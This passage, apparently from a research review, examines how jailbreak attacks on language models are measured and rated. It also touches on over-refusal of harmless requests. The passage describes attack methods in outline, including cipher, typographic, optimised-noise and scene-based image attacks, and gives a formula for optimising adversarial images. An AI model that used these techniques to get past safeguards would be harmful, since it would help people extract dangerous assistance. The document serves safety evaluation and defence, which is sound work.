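Scale AI ranks models by risk and puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 in joint first place, because the gap between them is within the margin of error. But Claude refused almost three times as many harmless requests as o3, as the second column shows. Claude 3.5 Haiku was no safer than o3-mini but refused harmless requests more than twice as often. DeepSeek R1 almost never refused a harmless request but gave by far the most harmful help. There is no single correct way to weigh the two scores against each other. To avoid refusing questions about poisons, a hospital might accept more risk than a homework app would.

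Fortress uses a fixed set of harmful prompts, so it has the usual weaknesses of a static test. Its over-refusal score counts only refusals, so it could miss a safeguard that quietly makes answers worse, like the one Claude Fable 5 had at launch.

Paired prompts are deliberately close to the boundary, so they measure how well a system distinguishes between similar requests. The refusal rate on live traffic measures how many users a filter affects, but most people never ask about nerve agents, so the average can hide frequent refusals for the few who have good reason to. Sharma and colleagues found that their improved classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole. It would be best to report both figures next to the attack success rate, measured on the same system with the same settings.

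### System details to record

A success rate for a closed product describes one system at one time. Other people can interpret it, or try to repeat it, only if the tester records at least the following:

- The start and end dates of the test, because the provider may change the filters without changing the model's name.
- The exact model version, since one name can cover different models, and the version named in each response if the system can switch to a substitute.
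- The interface, whether app or API, and the type of account, including any verification or special access. Any system prompt, search, memory or other tools belong here too.
- The reasoning level, since turning reasoning off doubled the multi-turn success rate on Grok 4.1 Fast.
- The filter status. This means which filters the tester knows were on, which ones the tester added or turned off, and whether they checked inputs, outputs or both, which also matters for image attacks. For each blocked request, the log should keep exactly what came back. Where the tester doesn't know whether a filter was running, the right entry is "unknown", not "none".

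## What counts as a successful jailbreak, and how serious is it?

Testers have to decide which answers count as successful jailbreaks. A model can agree to help and then give a useless answer. It can also give a detailed answer that is wrong, or a correct one that the attacker could have found with a search engine.

### Empty jailbreaks and StrongREJECT

Early jailbreak papers often counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, objected that many of these successes were empty, meaning that the model complied but gave the attacker nothing of use. They wrote a rubric for an AI judge, which first decides whether the response is a refusal and then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

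$$(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specificity}+\text{convincingness}-2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0 and a fully specific, fully convincing answer scores 1. If a model agrees to help but offers only a few generalities, its answer might get ratings of 1 for specificity and 2 for convincingness, for an overall score of 0.125. A judge that only looks for refusals would count the same answer as a complete success.

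An average of 0.5 on this score over 100 requests could mean 50 perfect answers and 50 refusals, or 100 mediocre answers. Most attackers would prefer the first. Publishing the share of answers above a stated score as well helps distinguish these cases.

A convincing answer may also be wrong, and an AI judge may lack the chemistry knowledge to detect the error. Scale AI's Fortress benchmark partly solves this with questions that experts wrote for each request, so the judge only has to check for particular content. But experts have to write new questions for each new request, while StrongREJECT's rubric works for any request.

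### How judge errors grow with retries

Timm and colleagues checked the AI judge behind FAR.AI's leaderboard against 600 responses that people had labelled. The judge agreed with the human labels 89.0% of the time. It counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. These rates imply that about 245 of the 600 responses were successful jailbreaks, and that the judge counted about eight of the other 355 as successes.

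A false-positive rate of 2.3% is low for a single try, but it has a much larger effect under best-of-k scoring. If the errors are independent, the judge will mark a request that never breaks as broken about 11% of the time at five tries and 90% at a hundred. These figures are rough because the 2.3% rate is based on only eight errors. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 4.4%, which would put the figure at a hundred tries between 67% and 99%.

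To see how this affects a published result, suppose that 20 of 100 requests each get past the safeguards on half of all tries, the other 80 never do, and the judge has the error rates above.

| Tries per request | Requests really broken | Requests reported as broken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 19% | 27% |
| 100 | 20% | 92% |

With one try per request, the judge's false alarms and missed successes almost cancel out, so the judge looks very accurate. With more tries, missed successes stop mattering because the judge has more chances to detect a successful jailbreak for the same request. But false alarms accumulate, and by a hundred tries they account for most of the reported success rate.

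In practice, a judge's errors are probably not independent. A judge may repeatedly make the same mistake on a few requests where even a harmless answer looks dangerous, and the reported rate would then rise more slowly than it would with independent errors. But an adaptive attack could make the problem worse, because a search that uses the judge's scores as feedback may find inputs that trigger the judge's errors instead of inputs that jailbreak the model. The final scoring should therefore use a different judge.

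The most reliable fix is for people to read the responses that the judge flags, as Hughes and colleagues did. In the invented example, a hundred tries at each of the 80 unbroken requests would produce 8,000 responses but only about 184 false alarms, which is a manageable number to read. If nobody can read the flagged responses, a best-of-100 result should at least be reported with the judge's false-positive rate on the same model and attack.

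FAR.AI's leaderboard mostly avoids false alarms because an attack has to succeed on at least 75% of a domain's requests. Missed successes are a bigger problem for the leaderboard. If the judge missed 23.6% of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would get a reported rate of about 69% and miss the 75% threshold. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the threshold on average. The search could therefore have overlooked some strong attacks on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

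However, 385 of the 500 expert attacks on Grok 4.5 passed the test in at least one domain, which would be surprising if the judge were that strict with every attack. The judge probably misses more borderline answers than clear ones.

### Do jailbroken answers lose accuracy?

Researchers can measure accuracy directly by using questions with known answers. Nikolić and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, took mathematics and biology questions, made models refuse to answer them, and then used jailbreaks to get answers anyway. They defined the jailbreak tax as the share of the model's original accuracy that it loses:

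$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_{\text{normal}}-A_{\text{jailbroken}}}{A_{\text{normal}}}$$

If a model normally gets 80% of questions right but 60% when jailbroken, it has lost a quarter of its accuracy, so the jailbreak tax is 25%. Nikolić and colleagues tested eight attacks on five sets of questions and found taxes of up to 92%. Attacks with similar success rates could have very different taxes. Larger models didn't reliably have a lower tax, even among Llama 3.1 models ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

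In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the jailbreak tax can be small on more capable models, which makes a high attack success rate more worrying than if the tax were always large. The researchers, from Anthropic, applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the jailbroken models on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. For each jailbreak and question set, the team tried ten ways of prompting the model and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

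When jailbroken, the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, lost 7.7%. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

The two studies probably disagree partly because they used different kinds of attack. In 19 of the 28 jailbreaks, the question is written in a cipher, so a model that can't decode the question can't answer it. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three models and found a correlation of 0.79 between decoding success and accuracy. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, so the accuracy lost to a cipher should shrink as models improve.

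Nikolić and colleagues' attacks included PAIR and TAP, which use another model to rewrite the question. The rewrite can leave out a number or a condition, and even a very capable model can't recover information missing from the question. None of the 28 jailbreaks in the Anthropic study needed another model to write it. The studies also tested different models, and none of the Llama models was as capable as Opus 4.6. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that a jailbreak tax measured for one attack and model applies to another.

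The average tax also doesn't show how much accuracy a skilled attacker would lose, because the attacker can choose the jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues used 25 harmful biology prompts to measure how often each jailbreak got past Anthropic's classifiers. Most almost never got through. Some complex ciphers got through 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking automatically searches for text that gets a request past a classifier. It got past the classifiers 92% to 100% of the time on the three models that had them, and it reduced those models' accuracy by less than 5%, since it leaves the question itself unchanged. But with only 25 prompts, a measured rate of 92% is compatible with a true rate as low as 75%. The rates also count as a success every exchange that the classifier didn't block, which could include some where the model refused.

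Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on harder tasks. The average loss was 12.0% on the set that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on the one that needed the most. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals lost 40%. But the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 did not seem to reduce the model's hacking ability on long agentic tasks.

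Multiple-choice questions are an imperfect test of whether a model can help someone carry out an attack. Still, Zhu and colleagues reasonably recommend that a safety case (a provider's argument that its model is safe enough to release) shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making the model much less capable. An evaluator could check whether a particular jailbreak does this by also running it on a few hundred harmless questions with known answers.

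### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A jailbreak can work every time and give accurate answers but still matter little. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had no agreed scale for judging how serious the reported bypass was. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, describes the order as unprecedented. Anthropic published a draft severity scale soon after the model returned.

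In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of the Jailbreak Rating Framework, a similar scale that covers only cyber misuse. It has four scores, each from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains what a 0 and a 3 mean for each score.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
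|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for only one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it to run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

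Capability gain and scope describe severity, while ease of deployment and discovery describe likelihood. The framework adds severity and likelihood to get a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the rating, so it matters more than the other three scores.

Simply adding the four scores would give some strange results. A well-known jailbreak that works for many kinds of attack and needs no skill, but gives no advantage over existing tools, would score 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 out of 12. A jailbreak that gives full access to the model's abilities, but for a single purpose and only after expensive work by experts, would score 3, even though it might let a government's hackers do something new.

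Anthropic's draft handles the first case by ending the scoring if the capability gain is zero. It also lowers the gain if a jailbroken model produces many wrong answers and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. This is one way a jailbreak tax could reduce a severity rating.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a different approach. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme run by Mozilla, scores a jailbreak out of 10:

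$$10\times(0.25V+0.15M+0.30S+0.30F)$$

Here V is the share of vendors affected, M the share of models, S the share of subjects the technique works for, and F the average quality of the output. A technique that affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% quality, scores 6.95. The formula has no term for capability gain, so a technique that made every model explain something already in any textbook could score 10 on this scale and zero for capability gain on the Forum's. 0DIN's score is useful for deciding which weakness affects the most products, but it is a much weaker measure of how much harm the weakness makes possible.

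### Estimating capability gain

One way to estimate capability gain is to run the same tasks on the jailbroken model, on the same model without safeguards, and on the best alternative an attacker could easily get. If their success rates on the tasks are J, M and B, the share of the model's advantage that the jailbreak unlocks is

$$\frac{J-B}{M-B}$$

This formula differs from the Forum's but has the same endpoints, where 0 means no improvement on existing tools and 1 means everything the model can do. Suppose the model without safeguards solves 80% of the tasks and the best alternative solves 60%. A jailbreak tax of 7.7% would reduce the jailbroken model's score to about 74%, preserving roughly 70% of its advantage over the alternative. A tax of 33% would reduce the score to about 54%, and the attacker would do better with the alternative. Even a moderate tax can therefore remove the whole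 gain if the model is only slightly better than the alternative.

An attacker's alternative to jailbreaking a closed model may be a model that refuses less often. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results for 1,849 cyber misuse prompts. The leading open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gave a prohibited response to 44% of them, while every leading closed model did so for fewer than 16%. For many of these requests, an attacker wouldn't need to jailbreak a closed model unless it gave better help than the open-weight one.

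Oathout and colleagues at Scale AI recommend scoring the user's request separately from the model's response. This helps distinguish a dangerous request that gets a useless answer from an ordinary-looking request that gets dangerous help. They also want cyber experts to judge what a coding agent built, which a score based on the wording of its answer could miss.

### An invented case

Suppose an expert spends several weeks and a large budget on a jailbreak that makes a model find flaws in one type of business software. The model finds more flaws than any available tool, but fewer than it would without safeguards, and the expert has to guide it throughout. A reasonable rating might be 2 for capability gain, 1 for scope, 0 for ease of deployment and 0 for ease of discovery. The first two scores are matters of judgement, and careful raters might disagree about them.

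A month later, someone publishes the technique with a program that runs it automatically. The scores for ease of deployment and discovery could both rise to 3, although the model still finds the same flaws. The final rating should rise too, because many more people can now use the jailbreak.

A year after that, a free model finds the same flaws without a jailbreak. Capability gain falls to 0, so the jailbreak is no longer a priority despite its high scores for deployment and discovery. The Forum leaves such problems to a platform's ordinary policies and standard security ratings, though it doesn't treat a score of 0 as harmless. The jailbreak's success rate could have stayed the same throughout, because the model's answers never changed.

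### Objections to the framework

Ratings are hard to compare over time because the baseline moves. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before anyone else would have been dangerous, but finding it today would add nothing because ordinary security scanners already detect it. A rating is therefore hard to interpret without its date and the tools the rater used as the baseline.

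A more serious worry is that ratings could fall while the world becomes more dangerous. If one company releases a model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every other model may give attackers less additional help. The other companies could then rate jailbreaks of their own models as minor. This seems right for deciding what to fix first, since fixing a jailbreak achieves little if attackers can switch to another model. But the lower ratings shouldn't count as evidence that the overall danger has fallen. Governments would need a separate measure of what attackers can do with all available tools.

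It is also unclear which baseline to use, though anyone applying the framework has to choose one each time. A novice may gain a lot from a jailbreak that gives an expert nothing, and black-market tools are difficult to test. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (June 2025) describes the choice of baseline as an open question.

The discovery score has a similar problem. A technique found using privileged access can score 0, even though an ordinary attacker might also be able to find it. A low discovery score for a finding like the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 would be partly a guess.

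Another objection is that companies may grade their own products. In AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI complain that developers assess jailbreak reports by their own opaque rubrics, and propose shared ones. A company has an interest in a low rating if a high one could lead to bad publicity or government restrictions. This makes the Fable 5 case awkward, because Anthropic proposed its scale just after the government had restricted its model, and its own tests suggest that the bypass would score low for capability gain. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* criticised the company for trying to set rules for the whole industry, but agreed that the bypass was minor at most.

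A public scale makes self-grading easier to check. If a company says that other models can find the same flaws, outsiders can try those models. Anthropic's draft also lets reviewers raise the final rating above the calculated one but not lower it. That rule only helps if the calculated rating is fair, and the company may still be the one choosing the scores. It would be better if the company published all four scores with its reasons and someone without a stake in the product also scored the jailbreak.

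The framework also doesn't extend to biological weapons without changes. A tester can run malware on an isolated computer to see whether it works, but can't safely or legally test a pathogen recipe the same way. The definition of scope would also need to change, because it is based on counting kinds of cyberattack.

Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will test version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21, 2026. The Forum advises against relying on the ratings before then. A useful trial would have several teams, including at least one from the company that makes the model, rate the same jailbreaks without seeing one another's scores. If the company's scores were consistently lower than the other teams' scores, its ratings would need outside review.

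## Are text or image attacks more effective against deployed safeguards?

Most of the attacks in these tests used text, but the leading commercial models also accept images. An attacker can put part or all of a harmful request in an image, and a safeguard that recognises the request in text may miss it there. Some studies report that images get past safeguards much more often than text, while others report the opposite. The studies tested different kinds of image on different models, and some put much less effort into the text version.

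### Three kinds of image attack

An attacker can add optimised noise to an image by changing its pixels in small steps that make a model more likely to give harmful answers. Suppose the attacker has a list of harmful prompts qₙ and wants the answers rₙ. The search looks for the image I with the lowest value of

$$\mathcal{L}(I)=-\log\prod_{n}\prod_{M}p_M(r_n\mid q_n,I)$$

where p_M is the probability that model M gives the wanted answer when it receives the prompt and the image together. Working out how to change each pixel normally requires the model's weights. Providers of closed models keep those secret, so the attacker has to build the image on open models and hope that it also works on the closed one.

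In 2024, images optimised to jailbreak some models looked unlikely to work on others. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 40 open vision-language models, which read both text and images. The optimised images always broke the models used to make them, even when eight models were used at once. The same images had little or no effect on other models, including some that shared the same language model or image-reading component.

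The exceptions were close relatives of the attacked model. In one test, an image raised the rate of harmful answers on three close relatives from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 88% on the model it was made for. Images optimised on eight close relatives of a target worked very well on most targets, but attackers rarely have eight open relatives of a commercial model to practise on.

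Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim that transfer was impossible. A later paper, *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), reports that its optimised images work on commercial models. It also reports that they outperformed text attacks, but that comparison used two older open models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-7B, so it is weak evidence about whether optimised images beat text on a current product.

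A typographic image is much simpler because it contains the request as written text. The attacker needs only an account that allows image uploads.

Other images convey meaning through what they show. For example, a harmless object might appear where a viewer would expect a weapon, so the model must infer from the scene what the object stands for. The attacker also needs only ordinary access and a program that generates or edits images. Many published attacks combine written text with such images.

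### Why images or text might work better

The main argument that image attacks are more effective is that providers have done much of their safety training on text. A model that has learned to refuse a written request may not recognise the same request in an image, and a filter that checks only typed text will miss it.

Azulay and colleagues found some support for this inside an open model, Qwen3-VL-32B. An internal signal linked to refusal was strongest for harmful text, weaker for harmful images, and weaker still when they disguised the request, whether in text or in images. Some of the apparent weakness of image safeguards may therefore come from the disguise.

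The argument for text is that it is more direct. A model can misread a blurred word or misinterpret a scene, and then its answer is useless to the attacker. If a model understands an image with probability U, and gives harmful help with probability C when it has understood, the attack succeeds with probability

$$U\times C$$

If a model understands only a third of the images, an image attack can't succeed more than a third of the time, even if the model never refuses. For ordinary typed text, U is close to 1. Text is also easier to vary, and attackers can choose from a large collection of published text jailbreaks.

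### Matched text and image attacks

Azulay and colleagues tested both arguments by building text and image versions of the same attacks. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench and four kinds of disguise:

- The cipher attack writes the request in code and gives the model a key.
- Object replacement puts a harmless object in place of a harmful one.
- Text replacement does the same with words inside a picture, such as the title on a book cover.
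- Riddles make the model infer the harmful idea from a series of analogies.

The table shows success rates on the four closed models, with text attacks first and image attacks second. The cipher and replacement attacks had five tries per request.

| Disguise | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher | 10.7% / 40.9% | 5.7% / 8.2% | 89.3% / 97.5% | 15.1% / 14.5% |
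| Object replacement | 8.1% / 4.1% | 16.9% / 11.5% | 58.8% / 52.0% | 19.0% / 45.6% |
| Text replacement | 8.1% / 12.9% | 16.9% / 14.4% | 58.8% / 32.8% | 19.0% / 48.6% |
| Riddles | 39.6% / 13.8% | 24.5% / 13.2% | 67.9% / 52.2% | no text result / 6.3% |

The study has 23 comparisons between text and images, including those on two open Qwen models. Images did better in 11 and text in 12. The cipher result on Claude Haiku 4.5, which the abstract highlights, is the largest advantage for images. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same cipher succeeded on 23 requests as an image and 24 as text. Riddles worked better as text on all five models with results for both formats.

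Even the large gap between image and text ciphers on Claude Haiku 4.5 depends on the subject of the request. The image cipher succeeded on 73% of cybercrime requests, compared with 6% for the text cipher, but both succeeded on 33% of misinformation requests.

The text and image versions of the cipher attack are the most closely matched. They encode the same words, include the same number of decoys and use the same instructions, so they differ mainly in whether the model receives the code and key as text or as images. The replacement attacks are less closely matched because the text version gives context in sentences, while the image versions use scenes or book covers. Both image versions are also compared with the same text version. "Five tries" doesn't describe the budget for the riddle attacks, because a request counted as broken if any combination of its candidate riddles worked.

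Allowing five tries instead of one raised the success rates of the image versions of the replacement attacks more than that of the text version on all six models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, text replacement succeeded more often as text with one try (6.1%, versus 3.6% as images), but more often as images with five (12.9%, versus 8.1% as text). One possible reason is that a model may misread an image on the first try and read it correctly on a later one.

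### Misunderstandings counted as failures

An attack can fail because the model refuses or because it doesn't understand the prompt. Azulay and colleagues' judges recorded these outcomes separately, but both count as failures in the success rate.

When attacks used the cipher, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 95% of text attempts but only 46% of image attempts. It misunderstood 37% of the image attempts and under 1% of the text ones. Among the attempts it understood, it complied fully with about 21% of the image ones and 4% of the text ones. The model's difficulty in reading the images partly hid its weakness to the image cipher.

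Misunderstandings also explain much of the weak result for image riddles. Qwen3-VL-235B, one of the open models, misunderstood 70% of the image riddles and 38% of the text ones. Excluding those attempts, its compliance rates were 56% for images and 55% for text. But Claude Haiku 4.5 still complied more often with text riddles (35%) than with image riddles (17%), so misunderstandings don't explain the whole gap.

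As models get better at reading images, some of these failures may become successful attacks. Zhu and colleagues' results with text ciphers support this, because more capable models could decode more of them. But better reading doesn't necessarily make a model less safe. The image cipher broke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14.5% of requests, compared with 97.5% for the less capable Gemini 3 Flash.

The judges also disagreed about 16% of responses, most often over whether an answer was a misunderstanding or full compliance. If there was no majority, the response got the lowest score. This rule is sensible if the aim is to avoid overstating success, but it may lower the scores of image attacks more than those of text attacks, because image attacks produced more misunderstandings.

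An output filter can work without interpreting the image, because the harmful answer is still ordinary text. Azulay and colleagues ran a very small open filter, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, on answers to the image cipher. It flagged most of the harmful answers and few of the refusals. A product could therefore be fairly safe even if its underlying model is vulnerable to image attacks. However, nobody had tried to make the answers pass this filter, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't use it to protect the tested models.

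### Typographic images

Typographic images allow a more direct comparison, since a tester can send the same words as text or as a picture. Hughes and colleagues tested both in their 2024 study of random retries. With 7,200 tries per request, their attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 87% of requests sent as text and 56% sent as images. Image attacks were also consistently weaker on the other models.

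The text and image attacks had equal budgets, but the text attack scrambled characters while the image attack varied fonts, colours and positions. Hughes and colleagues used the low-detail image setting for GPT-4o, which may have made some images harder to read. They turned off Google's optional safety filter for Gemini because an attacker would do the same.

Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues at Cisco sent 1,000 harmful prompts to four models, both as text and as images of black lettering on a white background. The prompts went straight to the models, so the test measures jailbreaking, although the researchers call it prompt injection. On GPT-4o, the success rate was 35.6% for text and 7.7% for clearly legible images. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 46.6% for text and 16.4% for images. Text and images had nearly the same success rates on Mistral Large 3 and a small Qwen model.

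Legibility had a large effect. Heavy blur reduced the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.7%, and lettering that was very small for the image's resolution also made attacks fail. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared each image with its original text using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The closer the two embeddings were, the more often the attack succeeded. This is consistent with typographic attacks working only if the model can read them, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4o and Claude resisted even the clear images much better than the text.

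Derner and Batistič (2025) got nearly the opposite result in *Beyond Words*. They sent requests in seven languages to three models, as text or as a plain image. Without added jailbreak wording, images succeeded more often than text in 19 of 21 model-language combinations. On GPT-4.1 mini, images raised the success rate from 1% to 5% in English, from 2% to 21% in Slovenian and from 1% to 32% in Valencian. In Valencian, the refusal rate fell by almost the same amount, from 83% to 51%, so the images mostly turned refusals into harmful answers.

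The choice of prompts probably explains much of the disagreement. Cisco used prompts that already contained text jailbreak techniques and often worked on GPT-4o and Claude, so turning them into images could easily make them less effective. Derner and Batistič started with plain requests that the models almost always refused, so turning them into images could hardly lower the success rate. Images may help someone whose plain request is refused, even if they work no better than a good text jailbreak.

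Language matters here because a provider may have trained its model on fewer unsafe requests in Slovenian than in English. The text and image attacks used the same translations, so the translations can't explain the gap between them. But an English-only test would have missed most of that gap.

### Prompts written by human red-teamers

People can adapt an attack to suit text or images instead of converting it mechanically. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025) asked 26 experienced red-teamers to write 363 prompts that included an image, plus a text-only equivalent of each. Seventeen people rated four models' answers without knowing which model wrote them or whether the prompt included an image. A follow-up tested the same prompts on the four models' successors, with 12 raters. The table shows success rates for text first, then images.

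| Developer | First test | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 30% / 8% | GPT-5: 26% / 27% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5: 14% / 7% | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 20% / 19% |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B: 64% / 61% | Pixtral Large: 60% / 50% |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus: 32% / 45% | Qwen Omni: 33% / 35% |

Across the first four models, text attacks were slightly more effective than image attacks on average (35% to 31%). But text was much more effective on GPT-4o, and images were clearly more effective on Qwen VL Plus. Both gaps had almost disappeared in the next generation. GPT-5 was about as resistant to text attacks as GPT-4o, but it gave harmful answers to image attacks more than three times as often as GPT-4o did. A result for one model may therefore be out of date as soon as its developer releases the next.

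Text and image attacks had roughly equal budgets, with one answer scored for each prompt. The red-teamers could rewrite a prompt after a refusal, so the effort behind each pair may have varied. The tests ran through APIs, and it is unclear which of the providers' filters were on.

The image prompts also differed from those in the typographic tests. In 211 of the 363, a harmless image accompanied harmful text, so a text filter could still check the request. Only 89 put the harmful text inside the image. Some pairs also differed in more than format. In one, the text version named a celebrity whom the image version only showed, so a model that won't identify people in photos could fail to help for a reason unrelated to the harmful request.

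### How much the image itself contributes

In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the image by keeping the harmful instruction in each of 313 requests identical across conditions. GPT-4o gave harmful help on 1.3% of requests sent as text alone, none sent with a harmless, unrelated image, and 28.4% sent with an attack image.

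Attaching a picture had no effect by itself, so the contents of the attack image made the difference. But the text condition was a plain request with no jailbreak, so the experiment doesn't show that this image attack would beat a text attack developed with the same effort.

Chen and colleagues also compared different image attacks. The table shows their success rates on the two closed models, with one try per request.

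| Attack | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep: written text in an image | 0% | 1% |
| MML: disguised text in an image, two versions | 81% and 83% | 2% and 0% |
| CS-DJ: a request spread across a picture with many parts | 28% | 32% |
| VisCo: an invented scene that gives the request a context | 26% | 3% |

MML was by far the most effective of these attacks on GPT-4o but almost useless on Claude, while CS-DJ worked about equally well on both. A tester who used only MML would miss this difference between attacks and conclude that images are a serious weakness of GPT-4o and no threat to Claude. The comparison can't show whether Claude's own training or a provider filter stopped MML.

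Small changes to an image can also affect how often an attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues tested two renderings of the CS-DJ attack, which differed in their padding and borders, on the open model Gemma-3-4B. One succeeded on 60% of requests and the other on 41%. With 313 requests per rendering, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A comparison of one rendering with one text prompt could therefore reflect the layout as much as the use of an image.

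The choice of judge can also affect the result. Chen and colleagues found that success rates from different judges typically differed by up to about 0.10, and in some cases by 0.18. If a judge makes the same errors on text and image attacks, the errors partly cancel out in a comparison, but they may not if the images produce more confused or incomplete answers, as they did in Azulay and colleagues' study.

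These findings make gaps of a few points hard to interpret. Twelve of Azulay and colleagues' 23 gaps are under ten points, including the cipher result for GPT-5.2, where image attacks succeeded on 13 requests and text attacks on nine. In the other 11 comparisons, images led five times and text six. The 30-point cipher gap on Claude Haiku 4.5 is much harder to attribute to the judge alone, but nobody has shown how much it would change with a different drawing style.

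Researchers also know little about which features of an image affect whether an attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues could link a difference in success to a single measured feature in only one case, where replacing pictures related to the request with unrelated ones lowered the success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by about 12 percentage points. They found no clear effect of this kind on their other four main models.

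### An 84% success rate for images

The highest recent success rate on commercial models comes from an attack that combines images with a lot of text. *Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, July 2026) reports that it succeeded 84.0% of the time on average against GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The best rival attack averaged 56%, about 28 percentage points lower. The abstract gives the advantage as 48.7%, which is the relative increase.

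All the rival attacks also used images, so this result doesn't show that image attacks are more effective than text attacks. The new attack also uses two prompts and succeeds if either works, so it gets one more try than a single-prompt attack. Its images contain written rules and role-play like those in text jailbreaks. The same wording might have worked well as plain text, but the study didn't test a text-only version.

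*MMJailBench* (2026), a benchmark that separates these factors, found that the prompt's framing had the dominant effect. The effect of putting the instruction in text or in an image depended on the model. This is a good reason to suspect that the wording inside Zhang and colleagues' images contributed to the images' success.

It is unclear which provider filters were on during the commercial tests. On an open model, Qwen3-VL, adding a filter that reads both text and images reduced the attack's success rate from 74.5% to 34.4% on one set of requests. A short defensive prompt, written to counter typographic attacks, reduced it further, to 12.6%. Neither defence stopped the attack completely, but an 84% success rate on one system is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a system with better filters.

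### Comparing text and images on a live product

The table shows whether each study gave text the same budget as images, and what is known about the provider's filters.

| Study | Equal budget for text? | Provider filters |
|---|---|---|
| Azulay and colleagues | Yes, usually five tries each | Unknown |
| Hughes and colleagues | Yes, 7,200 tries each | Google's optional filter off, others unknown |
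| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Yes, the same prompts in both forms | Unknown |
| Derner and Batistič | Yes, one answer each | Unknown |
| Ford and colleagues | Roughly, with optional rewriting | Unknown |
| Chen and colleagues | No, only plain text requests | Unknown |
| Zhang and colleagues | No text-only attack | Unknown |

None of these studies compares text and image attacks against a known set of deployed safeguards. They are better evidence of how models responded through an API on a particular date, and which type of attack was more effective varied by model.

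A real attacker would choose the best attack available, so the best text and image results for each model are more informative than an average. In Azulay and colleagues' tests, the best text attack succeeded on 24.5% of requests to GPT-5.2, and the best image attack on 14.4%. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best image attack succeeded on 48.6% and the best text attack on 19.0%, but there is no Gemini 3.1 Pro result for the text riddles that worked best on GPT-5.2. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the two were close, at 39.6% for text and 45.9% for images. The best image attack on that model, FigStep, succeeded on only 1% of requests in Chen and colleagues' single-try test of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

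These text attacks were mostly counterparts to the image attacks. A determined attacker could also use persuasion, long conversations or feedback attacks such as PAIR, so the best text results here are probably lower than what such an attacker could achieve.

The kind of attack matters just as much. Optimised noise is a poor choice for an attacker without access to a similar open model, unless the recent reports of transfer prove correct. Typographic images often work better than a plain request, but in the Cisco test they did much worse than text jailbreaks on GPT-4o and Claude. Ciphers and scenes can work very well on one model and hardly at all on another.

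Someone with a single try would often do better with text, because the try is wasted if the model misreads the image. In the replacement attacks, allowing five tries helped images more than text. But more tries don't always favour images. In Hughes and colleagues' study, text was still well ahead on GPT-4o after 7,200 tries.

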